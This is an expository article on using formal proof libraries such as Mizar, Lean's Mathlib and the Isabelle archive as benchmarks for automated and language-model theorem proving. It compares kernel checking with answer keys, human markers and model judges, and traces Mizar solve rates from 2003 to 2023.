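# Formal proof libraries as benchmarks for machine reasoning: what a proof checker settles and what it cannot measure

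## Proof assistants, formal libraries and automated provers

A formal proof library is a large collection of mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs, written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every proof. People write these libraries with proof assistants such as Mizar, HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, which are programs that accept or reject each proof the author enters. The contents range from facts like a + 0 = a to theorems first proved in the 2020s.

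Since 2003 researchers have also used the libraries as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing automatic systems. They take a theorem from the library, hide its proof, and have a system generate one. A program called a proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to grade it by hand. The number of theorems a system proves this way has become a common measure of how well machines reason.

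### One small theorem

"The sum of two even numbers is even" is an ordinary mathematical sentence, and it relies on the reader to know what "even" means and which numbers are in play. A formal statement is a mathematical claim in a language whose meaning exact rules fix, so it has to spell these things out. The Lean project's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, works through this theorem. With slightly different names, the statement looks like this:

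```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n)
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if there is some k with n = 2 × k. The theorem takes two natural numbers, m and n, and two assumptions, hm and hn, that both are even. The last line is the claim. Here is a proof that Lean accepts:

```
  := match hm, hn with
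  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The proof first unpacks the assumptions into m = 2 × j and n = 2 × k, for some j and k. It then uses j + k as the number whose double is m + n, which leaves the equation m + n = 2 × (j + k) to prove. The command `rw` ("rewrite") replaces m by 2 × j and n by 2 × k, then applies the distributive law, named `Nat.mul_add` in the library, to make both sides identical. The distributive law and the definition of `IsEven` are premises of this proof, meaning earlier theorems or definitions that it uses.

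If we change one symbol in the proof and offer j × k instead of j + k, the equation becomes 2j + 2k = 2 × (j × k). This is false for 2 + 4, where j is 1 and k is 2, because the left side is 6 and the right side is 4. The rewriting fails and Lean reports an error. The equation does hold for 4 + 4, because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are the same number, so a reader who tried only that case could miss the mistake. Lean requires a derivation that covers every m and n instead of testing individual cases.

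A proof can also fail by being incomplete, because an author can write `sorry` in place of a proof and Lean will process the rest of the file with a warning. This is useful for unfinished work and for setting problems, where `sorry` marks the proof to be filled in. According to the Lean language reference, Lean records each `sorry` as an extra axiom, `sorryAx`, so a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem will show the gap even if it is in an earlier lemma.

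An axiom is a statement that the system takes as true without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three axioms beyond the rules of the logic. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, the second allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection, and the third makes related objects equal in a quotient. The HOL family, which includes HOL Light, also has three standard axioms. Leslie-Hurd's *Package axiom* lists them as extensionality, choice and infinity. Mizar starts from a handful of set theory axioms in two foundation articles, and its software checks that everything else in the library follows from them.

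The textbook proof above is short because `rw` builds part of it automatically. Lean users call such commands tactics. They are programs that build pieces of a proof, and some are long and complicated. Lean expands whatever they produce into a complete proof in a much plainer language and passes that to the kernel, the small core of the proof assistant that applies the rules of logic. Every accepted proof must pass the kernel, so a bug in a tactic may stop a valid proof from going through but should not get an invalid one accepted. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write their own Lean checker, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions of Lean's logic and check them. The guide adds that the kernel is small enough for outsiders to reimplement, and several have done so, in Rust and in Lean itself.

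Mizar draws this line in a different place. Its users cite the facts that each line of a proof depends on, rather than writing tactics, and a built-in prover decides whether the line follows. Paulson (2026) explains in *Mizar*, a short history of the system, that this prover covers a class of "obvious inferences" and is designed so that it always stops. Because the prover decides whether each line follows, it belongs to Mizar's trusted base, the software and assumptions that must be right if an accepted proof is to be a real proof. Kernels and checkers do sometimes have bugs, which a later section discusses.

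A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers returns zero when the result would otherwise be negative, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard et al., 2025) lists accidental use of this operation among common mistakes and describes a prototype tool that warns about it.

### The main libraries

Andrzej Trybulec first presented the ideas behind Mizar at a Warsaw seminar in November 1973, according to the Mizar home page. *Computer Reconstruction of the Body of Mathematics* (Grabowski and Naumowicz, 2009) dates the start of the Mizar Mathematical Library to 1989. A library committee evaluates submitted articles and maintains the collection. In a June 2025 exchange on the project's mailing list, *Size of Mizar/MML*, Alex Nelson reported about 75,100 theorems and 14,100 definitions, based on a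 text search of the latest version. Most articles formalise the fundamentals of introductory mathematics, but some cover much more advanced topics, such as lattice theory and topological manifolds.

HOL Light is a much smaller system with a small core library. Rute and Morrison (2021) remarked in a forum discussion of library sizes that adding Flyspeck makes it much larger. In the Flyspeck project, Thomas Hales and collaborators formally proved the Kepler conjecture, mostly in HOL Light and partly in Isabelle. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls in space is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges.

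A library's size is a poor guide to what it contains. Computer scientist Freek Wiedijk keeps a list of 100 well-known theorems and tracks which have been proved in each proof assistant. In the 2025 talk *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, Eberl reported totals of 92 for Isabelle, 89 for HOL Light, 82 for Lean and 79 for Rocq.

Eberl is an editor of the Archive of Formal Proofs, which collects work in Isabelle. Its *Statistics* page lists 1,024 entries by 607 authors, with about 325,400 lemmas in 5.4 million lines. The archive is more like a repository than a textbook, and most of its entries are not used by any other. Baanen and colleagues estimate that about half analyse or verify particular algorithms, so they consider Mizar's 3.7 million lines arguably the larger library of mathematics proper. Isabelle checks only that the proofs are correct. Editors review submissions, but Eberl says they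 lack the time and expertise to guarantee that every entry formalises what its author says it does.

Lean's library, Mathlib, dates from 2017. Its contributors aim to build a single body of mathematics in which algebra, analysis and topology share definitions. Reviewers must approve every contribution. In a June 2026 talk, the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, said Mathlib had more than 270,000 theorems by more than 750 contributors.

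These totals are hard to compare because a "theorem" is whatever an author chose to state separately, and authors' habits differ. Nelson's Mizar figure excludes some 7,300 lemmas, each local to a single article, that a different counting rule would include. Eberl warns that such comparisons are apples and oranges, but still makes one. The same caution applies to a test that draws its problems from a library. The problems are the steps into which the library's authors happened to divide their work, so a famous theorem may appear beside a dozen lemmas that exist only to shorten its proof.

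### Programs that search for proofs

A proof assistant checks a proof that someone has supplied, while an automated theorem prover searches for a proof of a claim from given premises, without human help. E and Vampire are two of the strongest provers. Urban (2004), in *Exploring and Combining Deductive and Inductive Reasoning in Large Libraries*, observed that the people who built provers and the people who built libraries had paid each other little attention. In his doctoral work, he connected the two fields by writing a system, Mizar Problems for Theorem Proving, that translated the Mizar library into the language of the provers. It produced about 30,000 problems from complete proofs of theorems and about 630,000 much smaller ones from single proof steps.

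E and Vampire work by contradiction. They assume that the claim is false and derive consequences until two of them clash. For the even-number theorem, the starting facts would be these:

1. m = 2 × j
2. n = 2 × k
3. m + n ≠ 2 × x, for every x (the denial of the claim)
4. 2 × (x + y) = 2 × x + 2 × y, for every x and y (the distributive law)

Facts 1 and 2 turn fact 3 into 2 × j + 2 × k ≠ 2 × x. By fact 4 the left side is 2 × (j + k), so 2 × (j + k) ≠ 2 × x for every x. Taking x to be j + k gives a contradiction, which ends the search.

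A person sees this route at once, but the prover has to find it among everything else that follows from the four facts, most of it useless. The prover keeps two sets of formulas, processed and unprocessed. At each step it picks the unprocessed formula that its scoring rule ranks best, simplifies it, combines it with everything in the processed set, and adds the results to the unprocessed set. The unprocessed set stays manageable with four premises but not with forty thousand, and much of the research on these systems concerns which premises to supply and which formula to pick next.

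Machine learning entered at these two points. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) describes ENIGMA, an extension of E that learns from earlier successful searches. It trains on the formulas E picked in those searches, labelled good if they ended up in the proof and bad if they didn't. The learned model affects only which formulas the prover combines and in what order. Each inference still follows E's logical rules, so a badly trained model wastes time but cannot produce an invalid proof. The models learn from the structure of formulas and ignore the names of mathematical concepts, so renaming "even" throughout the library would not change their choices.

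A language model that writes Lean proofs works differently. It generates a proof piece by piece as text, and nothing in that process ensures that each line follows from the one before. It may cite a lemma that does not exist, or write j × k where j + k belongs. The kernel rejects these errors, which makes the output usable as mathematics. Developers can then let the model try again, usually with Lean's error message added to its input. The model's steps are not guaranteed to be valid, but it can draw on anything in its training data, including informal mathematics in textbooks and papers, and can propose an intermediate lemma that no mechanical rule would have suggested. Names matter a great deal, because a model trained on thousands of proofs that use `Nat.mul_add` can predict fairly well when to use it.

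In practice the two approaches overlap. Some Lean tactics are small automated provers. One of them, `grind`, combines several search methods and produces an ordinary proof for the kernel to check. When a language model writes `grind` in a proof, a conventional search program does that step, so the model's benchmark score depends partly on what the tactic can prove.

### Why the choice of logic matters for a test

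Proof assistants differ in their logical foundations, which matters for testing mainly because it affects how easily a theorem can be translated from the library for a prover. In the Mizar experiments, the provers E and Vampire work in first-order logic, where "for every" and "there exists" range over objects such as numbers or sets, but not over properties of those objects.

Mizar is already close to first-order logic. It adds a strong set theory, and a translator can write out its types (number, group, finite set) as ordinary conditions on sets. Pąk's *Mizar Set Comprehension in Isabelle Framework* explains that two features need more than first-order logic. Schemes, such as the principle of induction, are theorems about an arbitrary property. The other feature is Mizar's notation for "the set of all values such that". Urban's first translation left out the problems that involved these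 features. A later one replaced each use of a scheme with a copy for the specific property. So even for a single library, the number of problems in the test depends on the translation.

In higher-order logic, the foundation of HOL Light and of nearly everything in Isabelle's archive, a statement can refer directly to "every property" or "every function". A first-order prover can still attempt such theorems, but only after a translation that encodes functions and properties as if they were objects.

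Lean's logic is further from the logic that E and Vampire use. It is a dependent type theory, in which a type may mention a value, as in "lists of length n". A statement is itself a type, a proof is an expression of that type, and the kernel checks that the expression has that type. The software also fills in much of a Lean statement that isn't written on the page. In an example from the Lean textbook, a claim that fits on half a line becomes several lines of nested expressions when the hidden parts are displayed. A faithful translation would have to include all the hidden parts, so it is more natural to have a system write Lean directly. Language models can do this, which is one reason most of their tests use Lean, while the long series of measurements with E and Vampire uses Mizar and HOL Light.

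### From library to test

The first decision is to fix a version, because libraries change all the time. An older snapshot of the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* shows 220,675 theorems, some 50,000 fewer than the 2026 figure. Maintainers also rename and generalise theorems, and Baanen and colleagues note that code for one version of Mathlib may no longer compile with the next. New tactics cause a less obvious problem, since a theorem that once took twenty lines to prove may take one after an upgrade. Jakubův and colleagues therefore ran nearly all their 2023 experiments on the version of the Mizar library used in an evaluation about ten years earlier. After translation, that version has 57,897 theorems, including unnamed lemmas.

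The experimenters then keep each statement, remove its proof, and decide which results the system may use to prove it. A theorem may have a one-line proof from the theorem just after it, whose own proof depends on the first. Allowing that would be circular, so only results from earlier in the library count as premises.

Provers are tested in two settings, which differ in how many of those earlier results the system receives. The difference is large enough that a score in one setting is a poor guide to the score in the other. In the human-premises setting, which the papers call "bushy", the system receives the results that the human proof used. For `sum_even` those would be the definition of `IsEven`, the distributive law and little else, which is a strong hint about what the proof looks like. In the whole-library setting ("hammer" or "chainy" in the papers), the system receives everything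 that came before and must work out what is relevant. Jakubův and colleagues do this by using a fast, crude method to pick out 512 candidates, which slower neural networks then rank.

Testing a system that learns requires a further precaution, because if the hidden proof was in the training data, the system may only have to remember it. Jakubův and colleagues split the theorems at random into 90% for training, 5% for adjusting the methods and 5% for the final measurement. Such a split is easy to enforce when developers train a program from scratch on one library, but much harder for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, where Mathlib and its proofs are freely available.

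A benchmark also needs a limit on effort. A prover like E can keep deriving consequences indefinitely and solves more problems when given more time, so a score without a time limit means little. The main limit in the Mizar experiments is 420 seconds of processor time per theorem, which the system may divide among dozens of search strategies. For language models, experimenters usually limit the number of attempts, or the amount of text or computing the model may use.

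In a Lean test, the evaluation harness (the software that runs the system and records the score) inserts the proposed proof after the original statement and runs Lean on the result. It has to confirm that there is no error, that the proof uses no `sorry` or new axiom, and that the theorem proved is still the one in the problem. The Lean reference recommends a separate tool, comparator, when a proof's author may be trying to cheat. Comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, and compares the statement with a trusted copy. In a Mizar test, E or Vampire returns a chain of first-order inferences that proves the translated problem, so the result also depends on a faithful translation. A system's solve rate is the share of theorems for which it returns an acceptable proof within the limits.

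## Why a proof check gives a definite pass or fail

A solve rate is calculated from accept-or-reject decisions, so any mistakes in those decisions affect the score. Proof checkers make far fewer mistakes than other methods of marking mathematics. This is the main argument for testing machines on formal proofs, even though ordinary mathematical prose is much easier to ask for.

### What a pass certifies

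Because a proof checker applies fixed rules, two people who run the same versions of Lean and Mathlib on the same file get the same verdict. A sceptic can rerun the check instead of trusting the company that reports the score. The sceptic can also check the proof with an independent kernel. Lean's developers collect these kernels on a public site, where anyone can submit another. If two kernels give different verdicts on a proof, that points to a bug that might otherwise go unnoticed.

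Style and length do not affect the verdict. A clumsy forty-line proof of `sum_even` passes just as the short one does, and persuasive comments in the file make no difference. The checker also needs no reference solution. It accepts any valid derivation, including one that the people who set the problem never thought of.

Checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding one. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a program must choose among 10 possible moves at each step. There are 10²⁰ sequences of moves, but a checker given the finished proof examines only 20 steps. Real provers avoid most of the useless sequences and still need a lot of time, which is why the Mizar experiments allow 420 seconds per theorem. Occasionally a single step requires a long calculation, so harnesses tend to limit checking time too, and a proof close to that limit could pass on a fast computer and fail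 on a slow one.

A pass means that, according to the checker, the proof establishes the formal statement from the given axioms. But with a false axiom such as 0 = 1, every statement has a proof. If the checker has a bug, it may accept something that is not a proof. And if the formal statement differs from the problem its author had in mind, the proof is valid but solves a different problem.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) say that describing Lean benchmarks as "self-verifying" is incomplete. They follow a problem through five stages: the informal problem, its formal statement, the model's proof, the kernel's check and the reported score. The kernel gives mathematical certainty at one of these stages, and people have to validate the others.

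### What a failure leaves open

A prover's failure to find a proof is much less informative than a proof that passes the check. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. A program can list all possible proofs, shortest first, and check each one. If the statement has a proof, the program eventually reaches it. If not, the program runs forever, and in general an observer cannot tell whether a program that is still running will ever find a proof. When a prover reaches its 420-second limit, it might have found a proof with one more second or a thousand more years, or there may be no proof.

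Knowing where a problem came from removes some of this doubt. A theorem from a formal library has a proof, so a failure shows only that this system did not find one within these limits. Many Lean problem sets contain statements that nobody has proved formally, and some of those turn out to be unprovable. An experimenter can sometimes show that a statement is false by proving its negation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a program that looks for specific values that make a benchmark statement false, and a single such value explains every failure on that problem.

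A solve rate of 40% means that the system proved at least 40% of the statements under the stated limits. It might prove some of the rest with more time or more attempts.

The check also gives no credit for partial progress. A model that writes j × k instead of j + k in an otherwise correct proof of `sum_even` scores the same as a model that returns nothing, even though it unpacked the definitions and found the right plan. Such near misses are common in written mathematics. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had experts mark university-level proofs by language models on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. In analysis, the models often averaged about 0.88 but passed less often than that average suggests. Many of their proofs had a sound structure but one or two fatal gaps, such as confusing uniform convergence with the weaker pointwise kind.

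A mechanical check can give more detail than pass or fail. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, built a checker that tolerates small deviations in notation and reports the first real error in a proof. They found that leading models often had a good strategy but made mistakes executing it, which an ordinary pass/fail check would have hidden. Their proofs are in very small languages for propositional logic and equations, where notational slips are fairly easy to tell from real errors. The position of the first error is also only a rough measure of progress, because a mistake in line 2 may be trivial to repair, while one in line 40 may involve the whole difficulty of the problem.

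### Matching final answers

The easiest alternative is to ask for a number or formula and compare it with an answer key. This comparison is as mechanical as a proof check, but it ignores how the system reached the answer. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest C such that a + b ≤ C√(a² + b²) for all positive a and b. Trying a = b = 1 suggests C = √2, which is correct. A proof would also have to show that √2 is large enough for every other pair, but a system can skip this step and still get full marks.

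In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often a correct final answer comes with a flawed proof. They took competition problems from MathArena, a benchmark that scores final answers, and kept only solutions with the right answer. Former olympiad contestants then checked the reasoning. Three models had similar final-answer scores, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Of o3's answers, 59.5% came with a correct proof. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports larger drops, of up to 65.5 percentage points, when model judges examined the steps as well as the answer. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date, but the comparison still shows that systems with similar answer scores can differ widely in the quality of their reasoning.

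The answer key can also be wrong. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, mostly private problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. For each problem, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and it gets one point or none. When Epoch released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had fatal ambiguities in the question or mistakes in the answer key or verification script, according to Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

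That estimate was far too low. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42% after human review. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

A wrong answer key usually lowers scores, because systems lose points for correct answers. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported one case before the full review. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest tier, Epoch found faults in two problems that the model had solved. Other versions of GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-5 Pro had also missed credit. The tier had 48 private problems, so the two faults were worth about four percentage points. In a guide for engineering teams, Digital Applied (2026) noted that scores jumped after the June correction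 but the leading models stayed in the same order.

Expert vetting missed the errors in FrontierMath, and mechanical, repeatable scoring did not reveal them. A formal benchmark has no answer key, but its statements can be wrong, and repeating the proof check does not reveal those errors either. However, a false formal statement can have a formal disproof, which anyone can check.

### Human markers

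Someone has to read a written proof to mark it, and competent readers disagree. Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges label 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect, with about a tenth going to two judges. The pairs agreed 90.4% of the time. If both judges err at the same rate p, independently of each other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p of about 5%. The assumption of independence is generous, because a plausible but false step could mislead both judges, who would then agree on a wrong label. According to the paper, most disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, so clearer instructions could not have resolved them.

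*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that graduate and undergraduate assistants grading ordinary coursework gave the same rating for solution quality in 86.67% of cases. When they disagreed, it was often because one of them had missed a mistake.

Markers agree less often when they award partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad on the usual scale from 0 to 7. The researchers had planted errors in the solutions to match particular deductions in the marking scheme. The experts gave identical marks 58% of the time and differed by at most one point 85% of the time.

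*GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, reports agreement between experts grading graduate-level proofs as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. One pair of experts reached 0.77 on one set of answers but only 0.48 on answers from models prompted to reason step by step. The paper attributes part of the disagreement to different views of where partial credit begins and ends.

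Grading with partial credit records more about each solution than a proof checker does, but the marks are less reliable. A proof checker gives only a pass or a fail, with almost no disagreement about the result.

### Language models as judges

Because expert time is expensive, many developers now use language models to grade proofs, but the models vary widely in accuracy. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time, close to the rate at which two humans agree, while GPT-4.1 matched it 61.4% of the time. Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so marking every proof incorrect would have scored 64%. Most models were also less accurate when grading their own proofs. For example, o3 was 76.9% accurate on its own proofs and at least 84.8% accurate on those of each other model.

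QEDBench is a harder test because its proofs come from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Gonzalez and colleagues collected more than 1,300 proofs by five models, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them. Seven models then judged the proofs, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had also written some of them. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

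A judge's overall pass rate can be accurate despite such errors. The experts passed 67.7% of all proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 came closest of the judges, at 72.2%. But it failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed, and passed 39.6% of those they failed. Out of 1,000 proofs, that means about 83 wrongly failed and 128 wrongly passed, so more than a fifth of the verdicts are wrong, even though most of the errors cancel out in the overall rate.

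The judges' errors also depend on the subject and on presentation. Some judges were much too generous in combinatorics, while several were harsher in complex analysis than the experts, who accepted proofs that left out routine steps. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. The correlations were weak, about 0.16, but typesetting has no effect on a proof checker's result.

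Later tests tried to reduce false passes by requiring several favourable votes. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a proof passed only if all eight votes from a model judge were "no error". Human annotators still rejected 8.7% of the proofs that passed. The rule also excluded proofs that the annotators accepted, among them 68.4% of those with seven "no error" votes.

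Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, combined three inexpensive models and gave each a correct reference proof for comparison. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, the strictest rule required all three models to pass a proof. It still passed 45 proofs that humans had failed, and failed 76 that humans had passed. The 45 were only about 7% of the proofs that humans had failed, but one in seven of those the rule passed, because humans had failed most of the proofs. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes by the human graders, since their grades were the standard of comparison.

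The same judge may also give different results on different days. When Grayzel repeated the test on a sample of 200 proofs, one model's agreement with the human grades ranged from 83% to 88%. Some of this variation came from the random sampling that models use to generate text, and some may have come from the service that ran the models, which sent requests to a changing pool of providers.

### How grading errors distort a solve rate

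Suppose a system answers all 1,000 problems in a benchmark and gets 20 right, a true solve rate of 2%. A grader that rejects 5% of the correct answers and accepts 5% of the incorrect ones will accept 19 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones. The reported solve rate is then 6.8%, and almost three quarters of the accepted answers are wrong.

In general, if s is the true solve rate, a the share of bad answers accepted and r the share of good answers rejected, then

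reported rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

When s is small, the second term dominates, so the score mostly measures the grader's mistakes. The table applies the formula to three of the graders above. It uses the same error rates for other problems and other systems, though the actual rates are unlikely to be exactly the same.

| Grader | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Reported if true rate is 2% | Reported if true rate is 50% | Reported if true rate is 90% |
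|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers (Dekoninck and colleagues) | 5% | 5% | 7% | 50% | 86% |
| Three models, unanimous (Grayzel) | 7% | 22% | 8% | 42% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Gonzalez and colleagues) | 40% | 12% | 41% | 64% | 83% |

Grading errors also make progress harder to see. If the system's true success rate doubles from 2% to 4%, but the grader accepts 5% of wrong proofs and rejects 5% of correct ones, the measured rate rises from 6.8% to 8.6%, an apparent improvement of about a quarter.

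An experimenter who knows the error rates can solve the equation for s, the true solve rate. When that rate is low, a small change in the error rates changes the result a lot. If the grader accepts 4% of bad answers rather than 5%, a reported 6.8% corresponds to a true rate of 3.1% instead of 2%. The experimenter also cannot tell from the correction which of the 68 reported successes are real, which matters if anyone wants to use the proofs.

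Repeated attempts make false acceptance more likely. Developers often let a system try a problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt passes. If a grader accepts 5% of bad proofs and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 bad proofs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since a grader that rejects a bad argument once is likely to reject it again, but the risk still grows with every attempt. A sound proof checker rejects all 100, so a prover can make thousands of attempts at a theorem without casting doubt on the one that succeeds.

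### What informal grading can reach

Formal grading works only for problems that someone has stated formally. Grayzel expects most proofs to still need grading in natural language until formal verification covers the breadth of research mathematics. The First Proof project illustrates the kind of problem that needs such grading. Between 28 May and 1 June 2026, its organisers tested four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

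An expert can read the following two problems as they stand, but formalizing them would take extra work. One asks whether a geometric complex is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. Its contributor, Sucharit Sarkar, believes that the definition of the complex is completely new, so someone would first have to write that definition in Lean and check by eye that it matches the intended one. The other problem concerns an equation with random noise. It uses a notion of solution from a 2024 paper, and the solver is to assume that the paper's main results extend to the case in question. A formal version would need either proofs of those results or extra axioms.

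About 30 specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. They graded each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two grades. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions because its approach looked viable but would take substantial human work to repair. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, in metric geometry. A proof checker would have given the same failing result for all three unsolved problems.

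These grades depend on judgement, and some referees asked the editors where one category ended and the next began. The editors suggested treating revisions as minor if a mathematician in the field could fix the gap in a solution so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. This is a sensible test, but two referees can easily disagree on the result.

The referees also noticed things that a checker cannot detect. On one problem, they were impressed by a correct argument that differed from the human proof. Several solutions to another problem borrowed wording and even labels from a published paper without citing it, which the organisers say would count as plagiarism in a human submission. The referees also complained about gaps that would make a kernel reject a proof, however fluent the rest of it was. The systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail but dismissed the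 hardest one as "standard", or cited papers that did not contain the result they needed.

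## Counts of solved theorems in the Mizar and HOL libraries

A proof checker gives the same verdict on a proof today as it did ten years ago, so researchers can rerun an old test with newer provers and compare the counts. They have done this longest with Mizar, whose library has been available to automated provers since March 2003. One version of the library, with 57,897 theorems, has served as a fixed test since 2013. Provers solved 40.6% of its theorems in 2013 and 58.4% in 2023, in the whole-library setting with 420 seconds of processor time per theorem.

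### Early results on Mizar

In the 2003 experiments, the best provers of the time could prove about 40% of the theorems in the easier human-premises setting (Jakubův, Janota and Urban, 2024, *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention*).

Even in this setting, the prover has to select the facts it needs. A Mizar proof cites 12 earlier results on average, but it also relies on uncited facts, such as that the sum of two natural numbers is a natural number. The translation has to add these facts. *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40*, Kaliszyk and Urban's 2013 study of the library, reports an average of 328 formulas per problem.

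The whole-library setting is far harder. *Evaluation of automated theorem proving on the Mizar mathematical library* (Urban, Hoder and Voronkov, 2010) tested E and Vampire on it. *AI over Large Formal Knowledge Bases*, Urban's summary of the field's first decade, reports that E solved 2% of the problems without help, 6% with a filter called SInE, and 15% with the strictest version of that filter.

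SInE selects premises only by the symbols they contain. It first selects earlier facts that share symbols with the theorem to be proved, then facts that share symbols with those, and so on. Filtering like this helps because irrelevant premises soon use up the available time. It cannot make any more theorems provable, since whatever follows from 200 premises also follows from the 100,000 they were chosen from.

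Machine learning improved on this by using earlier proofs to pick out relevant facts. The best result on the whole library before 2013 was 18% of theorems proved. There, a simple statistical method, naive Bayes, ranked the available facts, and Vampire had 20 seconds to find a proof from the top 200.

### The 2013 baseline

Kaliszyk and Urban developed several such ranking methods. One of the most useful, k-nearest neighbours, finds the earlier theorems that most resemble the new one and suggests the premises used in their proofs. For the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, it might find an earlier theorem about the product of two even numbers, whose proof used the definition of "even" and some basic arithmetic. For each theorem, the methods learned only from the proofs of earlier theorems in the library, as they would have to if someone were still writing the library.

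The final test ran 14 combinations of a ranking method and a prover for 30 seconds each, or 420 seconds in total. Together they solved 23,478 theorems, or 40.6%. The best combination alone solved 27.3%. The next one alone solved 26.9%, but adding it to the first raised the total only to 31.1%. If their successes had been independent, the two would have reached about 47%, so they evidently solved mostly the same theorems.

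Kaliszyk and Urban chose such combinations by trying 70 ranking methods on a sample of 1,930 theorems. The best 14 for the sample solved 44.1% of it, compared with 40.6% for the 14 they ran on the whole library. Some of the methods had done well on the sample partly by luck. With enough methods to choose from, an experimenter can find a combination that suits a particular set of problems, so the relevant score is the one on problems that were not used to choose the combination.

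### How the 2023 system works

Jakubův and colleagues kept the library version and the 420-second limit so that they could compare their result with the one from 2013, but almost everything else was new.

They began with premise selection. With the same prover, a neural network choosing among the 512 candidates from a nearest-neighbour method led to 1,089 solved problems, against 870 for the nearest-neighbour ranking alone. The researchers also merged the rankings of different methods. If a fact has ranks r₁, r₂, … and the methods have weights w₁, w₂, …, its score is

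1 / (w₁/r₁ + w₂/r₂ + …)

and the lowest scores go to the top of the merged list. With two equally weighted methods, a fact ranked 1st by one and 100th by the other scores about 2, while a fact ranked 10th by both scores 10. The formula therefore favours facts that at least one method considers very relevant. That suits the task, because a proof fails if a single necessary premise is missing, while a few useless ones do little harm.

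The system also learned which formulas to pick during the search, using ENIGMA, the learning version of E. The best neural networks for this are slow, so faster tests first remove most of the formulas. One search proved that the closure of the rational numbers between a and b is the whole interval from a to b, endpoints included. It generated about 408,000 formulas:

- A fast model set aside 133,869 because the formulas they came from seemed unlikely to combine usefully.
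- A logical test removed 83,871 that other formulas made redundant.
- Another fast model rejected 64,364.
- The neural network scored the remaining 125,489.

The resulting proof has 359 steps and uses 38 facts from the library. E stores the formulas that the first model sets aside and returns to them if it runs out of others, so a wrong prediction at that stage delays a proof but does not rule it out.

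The researchers trained new models on the successful searches, ran them on the library, added the new proofs to the training data and repeated the process for months. The training data for the search models eventually included more than three million proofs, many of them different proofs of the same theorems. In the whole-library setting, the share of test problems solvable in 420 seconds with one family of models rose from 52.3% after the first round to 55.6% after the fifth. Part of that gain came from extra proofs the team had found in the human-premises setting.

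The 90:5:5 split described earlier gave the team a development set of 2,896 theorems for choosing methods and another 2,896 held out for the final measurement. The final portfolio has 95 parts, each of which runs one prover on one selection of premises for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. To avoid a large drop on the held-out theorems like the one in 2013, the team repeatedly split the development set into random halves, built a portfolio on one half and checked it on the other, and preferred portfolios that did about equally well on both. The final portfolio solved 1,749 of the development theorems (60.4%) and 1,690 of the held-out ones (58.4%), a much smaller drop than in 2013.

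With 2,896 held-out theorems, the sampling error is about 1.8 percentage points either way. The rise from 40.6% is ten times as large.

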